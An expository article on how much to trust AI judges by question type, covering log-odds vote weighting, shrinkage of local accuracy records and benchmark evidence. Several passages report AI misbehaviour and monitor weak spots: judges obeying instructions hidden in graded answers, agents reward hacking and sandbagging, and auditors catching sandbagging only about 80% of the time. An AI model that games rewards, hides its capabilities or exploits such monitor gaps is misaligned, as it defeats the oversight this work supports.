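# Should trust in AI evaluators depend on the type of question being judged?

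## What does it mean to trust an AI evaluator by its record on similar questions?

An AI evaluator, or judge, is an AI model that scores, ranks or checks the output of another system, usually another AI model. Developers rely on judges because AI systems now produce far more text, code and logs than people have time to read. Judges make mistakes, and a judge that is dependable on one kind of question can be close to guessing on another, so users have to decide how much to trust each verdict. The natural evidence is the judge's past record, either on every question it has answered or only on questions similar to the current one. The judge with the best overall record is sometimes not the one with the best record on similar questions.

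An AI judge's most familiar job is grading, where it marks a single answer or picks the better of two. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to grade open-text legal answers, argues for rubrics (criteria that the examiner states in advance) wherever someone may later want to audit the mark, but concedes that comparing answers in pairs can rank them more accurately. The survey also warns that AI judges favour long answers and can obey instructions hidden in the answers they are marking.

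A judge can also supply the training signal for another model. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes several responses to the same prompt, the judge scores each one, and training makes the better-scoring responses more likely. In the common variant that *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) examines, the training signal depends on how the scores within each group compare. The paper gives the example of eight responses, of which six score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. More than half of the possible pairs are ties, and the scores give no reason to prefer either response in a tied pair. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes explicit rubrics as standard for scoring both training responses and benchmarks, so a judge's errors can affect both how a model is trained and how well it appears to perform.

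In monitoring, the judge reads records of what an AI agent did and looks for misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson (2026) describe in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* how the evaluation group METR investigated a hack involving a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, and METR spent roughly $400,000 on having AI models analyse the evidence. METR later warned that one of these models often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. An evaluator is an overseer when its verdict also decides what happens next, such as whether an agent may continue.

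A panel combines several judges' verdicts on the same item, most simply by majority vote or by averaging their scores. Both methods weight every judge equally. The reasoning goes back to Condorcet, who argued in 1785 that if each voter is right more often than not, and the voters err independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) describes the hope that AI judges will make different mistakes because they come from different companies and are trained on different data.

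### Global accuracy and local records

Building a judge's record requires ground truth to score it against, meaning the correct answer or an expert verdict that stands in for it. This might be a mathematician's ruling on a proof or human readers' ratings of a summary. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a judge's score as good if it falls within a set distance of a human expert's score and as bad otherwise. Ground truth is often scarce, however. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Dylan, Quinn, Donnelly and colleagues, 2026) points out that people tend to lack it where they most need it, which is why they turned to AI judges.

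A judge's global accuracy is its share of correct verdicts across all questions, while its local record is its past results on questions similar to the current one. The local record matters because a single overall rate can hide differences between types of question, as Hall and Thompson's tests show. They set their AI auditors to raise false alarms on 5% of logs that contained no misbehaviour. The strongest auditors then caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on the scoring of its task, but only around 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do.

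People use judges' records in three ways. They can give better judges more weight in a panel's vote, select one or a few judges and ignore the rest, or decide when to escalate, which means sending an item to a human or a more expensive check instead of accepting the verdict. Comparing the judges with each other is enough for weighting and selection, but to decide on escalation, people need to know whether any of the judges is good enough.

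### Two judges and two kinds of question

Suppose two AI judges answer yes-or-no questions, 80% about whether a summary is accurate and 20% about whether a proof is valid. Judge A is right on 90% of summaries and 55% of proofs, or 83% overall. Judge B is right on 80% of summaries and 85% of proofs, or 81% overall. A user who settles disagreements by overall accuracy will always follow A, even on proofs.

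Suppose the two judges evaluate 10,000 questions, of which 2,000 are proofs, and err independently. They disagree on 930 of the proofs. B is right in 765 of those cases, or about 82%, and A is right in the other 165, but the global rule selects A every time. Following A on every question yields 8,300 correct verdicts, while following A on summaries and B on proofs yields 8,900.

The global ranking also depends on the mix of questions. If 80% of the questions were proofs, A would fall to 62% overall and B would rise to 84%, though neither judge had changed.

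A crossing occurs when one judge is better on one type of question and another judge is better on a second type. There are signs of this in real judges. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often two small OpenAI models reversed their own verdicts. GPT-4o-mini did so on 39% of coding items and 11% of reasoning items, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 22% and 32%. These figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, and the study had so few questions per category that its tests for differences between categories did not reach statistical significance. The results make a crossing plausible but don't establish how large crossings usually are.

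### The log-odds rule

How much more say should the better judge have? For independent judges with known accuracies there is an exact answer, which Nitzan and Paroush published in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). A judge who is right with probability p should get the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p)),

the natural logarithm of the odds that the judge is right. The panel adds up the weights on each side and adopts the verdict with the larger total.

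The formula follows from ordinary probability. B is right on 85% of proofs, so a verdict of "valid" from B multiplies the odds that the proof is valid by 0.85/0.15, or 5.67. A verdict of "invalid" from A divides those odds by 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. If the odds start even, they end at 4.64 to 1, which is the 82% probability found by counting cases. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the result is a weighted vote.

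| | Share of questions | A is right | B is right | A's weight | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 80% | 90% | 80% | 2.20 | 1.39 |
| Proofs | 20% | 55% | 85% | 0.20 | 1.73 |
| All questions | 100% | 83% | 81% | 1.59 | 1.45 |

Global accuracy gives the judges nearly equal weights, with A slightly ahead. On proofs, B should have more than eight times A's weight.

With only two judges, each right more than half the time, the one with the larger weight wins every disagreement, however small the gap. A weighted vote is therefore the same as selecting the better judge, and exactly as accurate. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) derives this in one line, and *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) describes it as making the better expert a dictator. The latter paper also covers a judge who is usually wrong. Its log-odds are negative, so the rule counts its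 vote for the opposite side.

In larger panels, a weighted vote can be more accurate than both the best single voter and a simple majority. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) considers five voters, two of them right 90% of the time and three right 60% of the time. Either of the strong voters alone scores 90%, and a simple majority of the five scores 87.7%. The weighted vote scores 92.7%, because the strong pair decides whenever they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't. The paper also defines a voter's competence as the chance of choosing correctly "on choices of this kind". The weighting rule has therefore always depended on some notion of question type, and a user who weights voters by their overall accuracy is in effect treating all questions as one kind.

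Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, assume that the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand, that the judges err independently, and that their accuracies are known. The first assumption is the easiest to drop, since anyone who knows how often each answer is correct can add the starting log-odds to the sum. If nine in ten submitted proofs are valid, the starting log-odds are 2.20 in favour of "valid", which outweigh the combined 1.94 from A and B. A proof that both judges reject is therefore still more likely valid than not, at about 57%.

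Independence is much harder to assume for AI judges, because they share training data and methods. Kohli's nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that a vote that assumes independence can pick the wrong answer with near-certainty, even when it uses each judge's exact accuracy. The formula also assumes that accuracies are known, but users have only estimates. Taken literally, it would give infinite weight to a judge that had marked three past proofs, all correctly.

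### Relative weight and absolute trust

A judge's log-odds depend only on that judge's accuracy, so adding or removing other judges doesn't change them. The sign of the total gives the panel's verdict, and under the rule's assumptions its size gives the chance that the verdict is correct. When A and B agree on a proof, the total is 1.94, which corresponds to an 87% chance that they are right.

Many panels rescale the judges' weights to add up to one. This changes no verdict, because dividing every weight by the same number leaves the larger side larger. But it discards the size of the total, which would show whether every judge on the panel is poor at the type of question being judged. Suppose two judges are each right on 55% of some type of question, which gives each a log-odds weight of 0.20, while another two are each right on 95% and have weights of 2.94. Rescaling within each pair gives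 every judge a weight of one half, yet when the judges in a pair agree, the first pair is right about 60% of the time and the second pair 99.7%.

For each item, the system that Li and colleagues built at the bank Wells Fargo predicts the probability that each of ten judges will come close to a human expert's score. It keeps the judges with the highest predictions and averages their scores, weighting each judge by its prediction divided by the sum of the kept judges' predictions. If it keeps two judges, predictions of 0.9 and 0.6 produce weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and so do predictions of 0.15 and 0.10. The system always returns a score, even when low predictions would justify withholding one. A user who wanted a warning could compare the predictions with a minimum before they are converted to weights.

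*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses such a record to decide when to accept an AI judge's verdict. The judge gives a verdict and estimates its own confidence. The system accepts the verdict if the confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise passes the item to a stronger judge. If no judge is confident enough, the system abstains. The threshold is set using a calibration set of items on which people have already given their preferences. In an experiment on summaries with 500 calibration items, the target was 90% agreement with human preferences. The system gave verdicts on about 56% of the items and met the target in 91% of its runs, whereas GPT-4-turbo, judging every item, never met it. The mathematical guarantee covers new items that resemble the calibration set, so a threshold set on summaries guarantees nothing about proofs. The choice of record therefore matters when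 deciding whether to trust a verdict at all, just as it does when deciding how much weight to give it.

Monitoring research already sets separate thresholds for each judge and setting. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses AI judges to rate a model's responses for reward hacking from 0 to 10. Because judges use different parts of the scale, each has its own cut-off in each training environment, chosen to give a false-alarm rate of 5%. Choosing these cut-offs does not involve weighing one judge against another. Several steps can still come between an alarm and the human response. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

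The two decisions can also call for different actions on the same question. On proofs, the local record supports following B over A, but doing so still leaves 300 wrong verdicts in 2,000. If the user instead sends all 930 disputed proofs to a mathematician who is always right, 135 errors remain, because A and B are wrong together on those proofs and nobody checks them further. Whether avoiding 165 errors is worth 930 expert checks depends on how much harm an error does, and errors in opposite directions seldom do equal harm. Dylan and colleagues make this point about judges of AI agents, where a false fail wastes a retry or a sample, while a false pass can put a broken agent into use.

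## How much does an evaluator's accuracy change with the type of question?

A single AI judge's agreement with ground truth can differ by 20 percentage points or more between types of question. Whether users should weight their judges differently for each type depends on how the other judges do on the same questions. If every judge does worse on proofs than on summaries, and the same judge is best at both, users should trust the whole panel less on proofs but have no reason to follow a different judge, as they would if another judge were best on proofs. In panels of three or more, the ideal weights can also change when the gaps between judges grow or shrink without changing their ranking.

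To tell these cases apart, we need results for the same judges on several types of question. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that agreement between AI judges and medical experts ranged from 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. But the studies used different judges as well as different tasks, so we can't tell how much of the variation came from each.

### How rankings change between benchmarks

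Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers, with human experts' preferences as the ground truth. JudgeBench supplied 350 items in areas such as mathematics and coding, with labels that reflect correctness rather than taste. RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. The researchers ranked the judges by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

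κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the paper's full results, the largest change in rank is 15 places, for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, although the abstract gives the largest change as 14. The table gives κ for six of the judges, with their ranks out of 21 in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
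|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 (8) | 0.309 (18) | 0.745 (18) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |

Some of this movement is noise. The 13 judges ranked fifth to 17th on MT-Bench all have κ values between 0.430 and 0.465. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but if the 2,391 comparisons were independent and the chance agreement rate were about a third, each value would have a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.03. The order of those 13 judges is therefore close to arbitrary.

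But noise cannot explain all of the disagreement between MT-Bench and JudgeBench. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If the two benchmarks truly ranked the judges the same way, sampling error of this size would lower the correlation only to roughly 0.85 to 0.9, but the actual correlation is 0.50. JudgeBench and RewardBench correlate at 0.89, so MT-Bench is the one that ranks the judges differently.

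One likely reason is that judges score higher on MT-Bench when they share human tastes. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes with simple predictors that used only the surface form of the answers. Ties may be another reason. Raw agreement of 85% with a chance rate of one third should give a κ of about 0.78, but judges with that much raw agreement on MT-Bench have a κ of around 0.48. This is most likely because Norman and colleagues left human ties out of raw agreement but counted them in κ. If so, the MT-Bench ranking partly reflects how often each judge declares a tie.

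The study's settings may also have changed some judges' rankings. The researchers switched off or limited step-by-step reasoning in many of the models that have it, which probably reduces accuracy more when checking mathematics than when predicting preferences. Their list of settings shows no such limit for GPT-oss 120B, which rose from 12th on MT-Bench to sixth on JudgeBench. It also shows none for Minimax, although the researchers elsewhere include Minimax among the restricted models.

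Llama and Minimax swap ranks between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, but the gap is much larger on JudgeBench. In raw agreement, Llama leads on MT-Bench by 84.1% to 82.8%, while Minimax leads on JudgeBench by 86.8% to 66.4%. Using Minimax instead of Llama for both would therefore lose about one percentage point on preferences (MT-Bench) and gain 20 on correctness (JudgeBench).

Evaluators' rankings can also change when the type of question stays the same. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate the toxicity of 521 sentences, using 12 combinations of prompt and rating scale. GLM-5.3 ranked first with four of the combinations and ninth with two others. A model's record on one type of question therefore may not hold if the prompt or scale changes.

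### A possible crossing between two small judges

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) gives a more direct example of a crossing. A small version of GPT-2, far weaker than today's models, wrote three answers to each of 100 questions. Nine people and two AI judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored each answer from 0 to 100. The table shows the correlation between each judge's scores and the average human score, and the average absolute difference between them.

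| | LLaMA correlation | Qwen correlation | LLaMA error | Qwen error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.592 | 0.678 | 25.8 | 19.5 |
| Instruction following | 0.462 | 0.154 | 24.6 | 16.4 |
| Mathematics | 0.026 | 0.506 | 36.0 | 17.3 |
| Reasoning | 0.076 | 0.130 | 25.5 | 18.3 |
| Writing | 0.156 | 0.132 | 26.6 | 21.7 |

LLaMA has a higher correlation than Qwen on instruction following but a lower one on mathematics. Qwen's overall correlation is higher, at 0.340 to LLaMA's 0.275, so a user who chose by the overall figure would pick the judge that appears weaker on instruction following.

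Each category has only 20 questions and 60 answers. If the answers were independent, the 95% intervals for instruction following would be 0.24 to 0.64 for LLaMA and −0.10 to 0.39 for Qwen. For mathematics, they would be −0.23 to 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.29 to 0.67 for Qwen. The true intervals are wider because three answers to the same question provide less information than answers to three different questions. If each question's three answers counted as one observation, the mathematics intervals would overlap, as the instruction-following intervals already do.

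Because both judges scored the same answers, the difference between them is somewhat less uncertain than their separate intervals suggest. Even so, the evidence is much stronger for Qwen's lead in mathematics than for LLaMA's lead in instruction following, and the judges' ranking reverses between the two types of question only if both leads are real.

The crossing also disappears when accuracy is measured by error instead of correlation. Qwen's scores are closer than LLaMA's to the human scores in all five categories, including instruction following. LLaMA overrates answers by 23 points on average, which increases its error but doesn't change its correlation. Someone who wants to rank answers might therefore prefer LLaMA for instruction following, while someone who applies a fixed pass mark to the raw scores should prefer Qwen in every category.

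### Why high agreement can hide poor reliability

Safety judgments show how much a result can depend on the measure. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges responses to two groups of requests. One group had 300 requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions such as hiring, and the other had 56 requests about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. The judges answered yes or no on six criteria, including whether the response was safe, whether it was helpful and whether it was a refusal.

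The researchers measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like κ but can handle more than two raters. Pairs of judges agreed 92% of the time on the safety of English responses about violence and similar subjects, and alpha was 0.60. They agreed 74% of the time on those about regulated advice and decisions, but alpha was −0.04, which means their agreement was no better than chance.

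Two judges can agree often by chance when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose each judge labels 95% of responses safe, choosing which ones at random. They will both answer "safe" on 90.25% of responses and both answer "unsafe" on 0.25%, so they will agree 90.5% of the time. All of that agreement is due to chance, so their agreement after correcting for chance is zero.

A single dissenting judge can have a similar effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most responses on regulated advice unsafe, on the grounds that AI models should not give such advice, while the other judges mostly marked them safe. If five judges always answered "safe" and a sixth always answered "unsafe", agreement would be 67%, because ten of the 15 pairs of judges would agree on every response. But the verdicts would not help a user tell which responses were safer.

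A low alpha doesn't prove poor judging either. Refusals were extremely rare in the regulated group, and the judges agreed about them 99.77% of the time in both English and Arabic, but alpha was 0.40 in English and 0.60 in Arabic. In Telugu, the judges agreed 99.19% of the time and alpha was 0.05. When nearly every answer is the same, a few verdicts can change alpha a lot. Measuring how well the judges recognise refusals would require a test set with more of them.

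Raw agreement is also a poor way to compare criteria that use different scales. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), AI judges matched the consensus of five experts on 89% of memorization labels, 92% of validity labels and only 66.7% of structure scores. But structure had the highest κ, at 0.84, compared with 0.82 for validity and 0.77 for memorization. Structure was scored on five levels, and the version of κ used for it counts near misses as partial agreement. All but two of the 135 structure scores were within one level of the experts' consensus.

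Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no ground truth, so their results cannot show whether Haiku or the other five judges were right about regulated advice. The disagreement is a reason for escalating such cases, but not for giving more weight to any particular judge.

Much disagreement about safety may come from some judges being stricter than others on everything. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analysed ratings on AILuminate, a safety benchmark covering 12 categories of hazard. Differences between the judges' average ratings accounted for 43.8% of the variation, and their differing reactions to particular items accounted for another 16.7%. The paper recommends recalibrating or removing a judge to address differences in average ratings. A user who mistook general strictness for a weakness on one type of question would apply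 the wrong remedy.

### Difficulty that judges share

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that judges can keep their order across subjects. It tested 21 judges on pairs of conversations in which one conversation contained a single planted flaw. To succeed, a judge had to pick the worse conversation, find the flawed turn and name the type of flaw. The conversations covered machine learning, biomedicine and finance, with around 200 pairs in each field. Rank correlations between fields ranged from 0.95 to 0.97. GPT-5.4 ranked tenth in machine learning and fifth in finance, but the margins of error on its ratings were 90 points or more, large enough to account for the difference.

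The type of flaw mattered far more. Tang and colleagues rated judges and conversation pairs on a single Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, where a higher rating means a stronger judge or a harder pair. Pairs in which the assistant failed to ask a necessary clarifying question had a median rating of 1525, against 849 for pairs with an unnecessary refusal. For Claude Haiku 4.5, rated 1505, these figures imply success on about 47% of typical clarification pairs and 98% of typical refusal pairs. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the top judge at 1959, they imply 92% and nearly 100%. But the method gives each judge a single skill rating, which assumes that judges rank in the same order on every type of flaw. It can therefore measure how hard a type of flaw is for judges in general, but not whether one judge is better than another on some types and worse on others.

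Weak judges can also look like specialists when they are not. The lower-ranked judges tended to label flaws of all kinds as evasion, and the worst of them overused the label by about 42 percentage points. Such a judge will often be right when the flaw really is evasion, because it gives that answer so often. Sorting its results by the true type of flaw would therefore make it look good at detecting evasion.

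Tang and colleagues found one case where two strong judges changed order, depending on which model had written the conversations. On the original conversations, written by GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 ranked second and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked 11th. When Opus wrote the conversations, it rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh. The other 19 judges kept almost the same order, although this second ranking was based on only 107 pairs. These two judges' rankings depended much more on which model wrote the conversations than on their subject. The task format also mattered. When judges scored conversations one at a time instead of comparing them, the rank correlation with the original order fell to 0.81.

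Several judges can do poorly on the same criterion. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 with experts on four qualities of summaries. On factual consistency, Gemma 3's agreement with the experts reached an alpha of 0.65. On fluency, both judges had negative agreement with the experts because they scored the summaries much lower than the experts did. Giving one judge more weight than the other would do little to fix this shared error.

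Results labelled with the same criterion, such as "fluency", may come from different tasks. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers used SummEval, a standard benchmark of summaries. The original human raters compared five summaries at a time and scored fluency from 1 to 5. Later studies asked AI judges to score from 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, or to choose between two summaries, and some changed or omitted the definition of fluency.

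### Whether gaps shrink as judges improve

On questions with checkable answers, the accuracy of newer judges varies less between benchmarks. In the comparison by Norman and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with the ground truth on 88.3% of RewardBench pairs but only 66.7% of JudgeBench items, a gap of about 22 percentage points. The gap was 13 points for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 94% and 97% on both benchmarks.

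Judges have improved much more slowly at predicting human preferences. GPT-4o agreed with 83.2% of MT-Bench preferences, GPT-5.4 with 83.6% and the two leading judges with about 85%. MT-Bench was easier than JudgeBench for GPT-4o but is harder for the two leading judges. Judges may have stopped improving at predicting preferences, or the preferences may be too inconsistent for any judge to do much better.

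In 2026, Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten models as judges, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The judges marked 600 answers to very hard exam questions, with the correct answer given for comparison, and their average accuracy was 96.5%. Changing the judge shifted accuracy by an average of 1.2 points overall, but by 12.7 points on 47 ambiguous items. A larger gap was to be expected on those items, because the researchers defined them as the ones on which the judges disagreed most. For most other items, the researchers treated the judges' consensus as ground truth, which hides any error that nearly all the judges made.

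Subjective ratings were harder for these models too. On a seven-point scale, their average error exceeded half a point in 83% of the set-ups for toxicity, but in only 3% of those for sentiment (how positive or negative a sentence is). People agreed with each other less about toxicity, so some of the difference may come from the ground truth.

Judges with similar accuracy can still make opposite mistakes. On the 124 exam answers where the judges nearly all agreed, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting correct answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong ones. Another Gemini model had written the answers, so self-preference may explain part of this difference. A rejection from Gemini 3.7 Flash, the more lenient judge, is stronger evidence than an acceptance, but a single accuracy figure for each judge does not show this.

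When two judges disagree, a small accuracy gap between strong judges can favor the better one as much as a large gap between weak judges. If two judges are right 98% and 95% of the time and err independently, the better one is right in 72% of their disagreements. For judges who are right 75% and 55% of the time, the figure is 71%. But the strong judges disagree on only about 7% of questions, compared with 48% for the weak ones, so choosing the better judge prevents fewer errors for the strong pair.

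## How much data does a local record need before it is worth using?

Suppose a judge is right about 80% of the time overall, and its true accuracy typically varies by five to ten percentage points between types of question. A local record then becomes a better guide than global accuracy once it covers between 16 and 64 questions. A shorter record still helps if users combine it with global accuracy. Finding out which of two similar judges is better takes far more data, often several hundred questions.

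### The break-even point

A user can estimate a judge's accuracy on proofs from its results on past proofs, or assume that it does as well on proofs as it does overall. The first estimate, the local one, depends partly on chance. If the judge's true accuracy on proofs is p and the record covers n independent proofs, the variance of the error is p(1 − p)/n. At p = 0.8 and n = 10, the standard deviation is 0.126, so the local estimate is typically off by about 13 percentage points.

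Global accuracy usually rests on enough questions for luck to matter little, but it is off by however much the judge's accuracy on proofs differs from its average. Let t be the standard deviation of the judge's true accuracy across types of question. The variance of the error is then t², however long the global record is. The local figure has the smaller expected error when

n > p(1 − p)/t².

At p = 0.8, the break-even point is 16 questions if t is 0.10, 64 if t is 0.05 and 400 if t is 0.02. Judge A in the earlier example was right on 90% of summaries and 55% of proofs. If it judges four summaries for every proof, its t is 0.14, and its record on seven or eight marked proofs would be a better guide to its accuracy on proofs than its global accuracy of 83%.

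For a given t, stronger judges need shorter records, because their results depend less on luck. At p = 0.95 and t = 0.05, the break-even point is 19 questions. But the accuracy of a judge that is right 95% of the time has little room to vary, so its t may be smaller. If t is only 0.02, the break-even point rises to about 120 questions.

The sample size in the formula is the number of independent questions. If a judge marks three answers to each question, as in Tiwari's comparison, and its errors on the three have a correlation of 0.5, then 60 such answers provide only as much information as 30 independent ones.

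### Combining the two records

Users don't have to choose between the local and global figures. They can average them, with weight w on the local figure and 1 − w on the global one. If the two errors are unrelated, the variance of the combined error is

w²p(1 − p)/n + (1 − w)²t²,

which is smallest when

w = n/(n + k), where k = p(1 − p)/t².

This method is called shrinkage. It moves an estimate towards a broader average, and moves it further when there is less data. The constant k is the break-even number from earlier, and it works like k imaginary extra questions on which the judge performed at its global rate. When n equals k, the local and global figures each get half the weight, and the combined estimate has half the error variance of either figure alone.

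Suppose a judge with 83% global accuracy has marked ten proofs, six of them correctly. The table shows how far its estimated accuracy on proofs should fall and the log-odds weight each estimate would give it in a panel.

| | k | Weight on the local record | Estimated accuracy | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local record only | – | 100% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Shrinkage, t = 0.10 | 14 | 41% | 73% | 1.02 |
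| Shrinkage, t = 0.05 | 56 | 15% | 80% | 1.36 |
| Global record only | – | 0% | 83% | 1.59 |

In theory, then, a local record has no minimum length. If k is 16, even one marked question reduces the error variance by about 6%. In practice, users have to estimate t, and collecting labels for every type of question costs money.

Shrinkage also prevents the infinite weights that the log-odds rule gives to judges with short but perfect records. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, gives a judge with c correct verdicts out of n the weight

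ln((c + 1)/(n − c + 1)).

Li's formula adds one imaginary correct verdict and one wrong one to the record. Three correct verdicts out of three then produce a weight of ln 4, or 1.39, the same as for a judge known to be right 80% of the time. But the formula pulls every judge's estimated accuracy towards 50%. The judge that was right on six proofs out of ten would get a weight of 0.34, even if it had been right on 83% of thousands of other questions. Pulling the estimate towards the judge's global accuracy instead would use that evidence.

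### Estimating how much accuracy varies

Users cannot observe t directly, because the accuracies they measure vary partly by chance. The variance of those accuracies across types should be about t² + p(1 − p)/n, so users can estimate t² by subtracting p(1 − p)/n from the variance they measure.

Suppose a judge averages 80% over 20 types of question, with 25 questions of each type, and its measured accuracies have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Luck accounts for 0.16/25, or 0.0064, of the measured variance of 0.0121, which is more than half. The remaining 0.0057 implies that t is about 0.075 and k is 28. If subtracting the variance due to luck gives a negative number, the accuracies vary no more than luck would produce, and the user should set t to zero and rely on global accuracy.

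Twenty question types are too few to estimate t precisely for one judge. In this example, the 95% range runs from zero to about 0.12. If ten judges had the same t and made independent errors, their 200 measured accuracies would narrow the range for t to 0.06–0.09 and the range for k to 20–49. The ranges would narrow less if the judges made the same mistakes.

When t is used to divide weight among judges, it should exclude any change they all share. If every judge does about 13 points worse on proofs, each judge's estimate should shrink towards its global accuracy minus 13 points, and t should measure only how much individual judges differ from that shared drop. This judge-specific t can be much smaller than the full one. A user might therefore have enough data to see that the whole panel is weak on proofs, and to escalate those questions, long before having enough to give the judges different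 weights.

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, found signs that the judge-specific part is small among different qualities of the same text. They estimated how reliably each judge compared texts, first with one reliability value per judge and then with a separate value for each quality, such as the coherence of a summary. One value per judge was often enough. Their method infers reliability from the judges' comparisons, without human labels, so it cannot detect mistakes that all the judges share. The finding also may not apply to tasks as different as judging summaries and judging proofs, because the coherence and fluency of a summary are much more alike.

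When labels are scarce, users can draw on other datasets for information about how much accuracy varies. In *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer*, Qu, Choi and colleagues (2025) model the accuracy of a panel's judgments with a mixture of beta-binomial distributions, which allow accuracy to vary from item to item. They learn the distribution on public datasets and use it as the starting point for a new dataset. How much this reduces the number of labels needed depends on how closely the old data resemble the new.

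The same idea applies to judges that give scores. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, corrects a judge's score j by predicting the human score as α + βj, where α adjusts for strictness or leniency and β for how far the judge spreads its scores. Five labelled items give almost no information about β on a new rubric. Morandi therefore describes partial pooling, which pulls each rubric's α and β towards the averages for all rubrics, but the experiments used only one rubric and a simulated judge, so they didn't test whether pooling works. Morandi also advises that if β is probably below about 0.3, the user should investigate the judge instead of correcting its scores, because the judge hardly tracks human opinion on that rubric.

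### Telling two judges apart

Estimating one judge's accuracy to within ten points is much easier than showing that it is five points better than another. Suppose two judges are truly right on 80% and 85% of proofs. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each judge must mark about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15)/0.05² ≈ 900

proofs, if the judges mark separate sets. That means 1,800 labelled proofs altogether, far more than the ten or so test questions that panels of human experts commonly use.

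Giving both judges the same proofs cuts this number. The same 900 labels can then serve both judges, and fewer are needed if the judges tend to make the same mistakes, although shared mistakes also make agreement within a panel less informative. With separate sets, one judge may do better because its proofs were easier. Shared proofs remove this source of luck, and only the proofs on which the judges disagree affect the comparison. If only the better judge is right on 7.5% of proofs and only the other is right on 2.5%, about 310 proofs are enough.

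A user who only has to pick one judge doesn't need a statistically significant difference. If each judge is tested on a separate set of 50 proofs, the better one scores higher about 75% of the time, counting ties as half. Picking the higher scorer gives an expected accuracy of 83.7%, compared with 82.5% for picking at random. But it would be a mistake to treat the measured gap as the true one and give the higher scorer's judgments much more weight.

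Users also need more labels if they want to know which mistakes a judge makes. If nine in ten submitted proofs are valid, 60 labelled proofs include only about six invalid ones from which to estimate how often the judge accepts invalid proofs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes a similar point about judges that sort answers into several categories, where correcting for a judge's errors requires an estimate of how often it confuses each category with each of the others. There are two such rates for two categories but 20 for five, and each category needs enough labelled examples of its own.

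### Why the best record is often lucky

Suppose ten judges each have an 80% chance of being right on any question, make independent errors and mark 20 questions each. The highest score among them will average about 93%, and there is a 90% chance that at least one judge will get 18 or more right. A user who took 93% as the top scorer's true accuracy would give that judge a log-odds weight of about 2.6, nearly twice the 1.4 that each of the ten should get.

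Local records create more chances to make this mistake. If the same ten judges mark 20 questions from each of ten types, the user will find an apparent specialist for every type, each scoring around 93%, even though none of them is a real specialist. If the judges shared many errors, the gaps between their scores would be smaller, but the winner's score would still tend to be too high.

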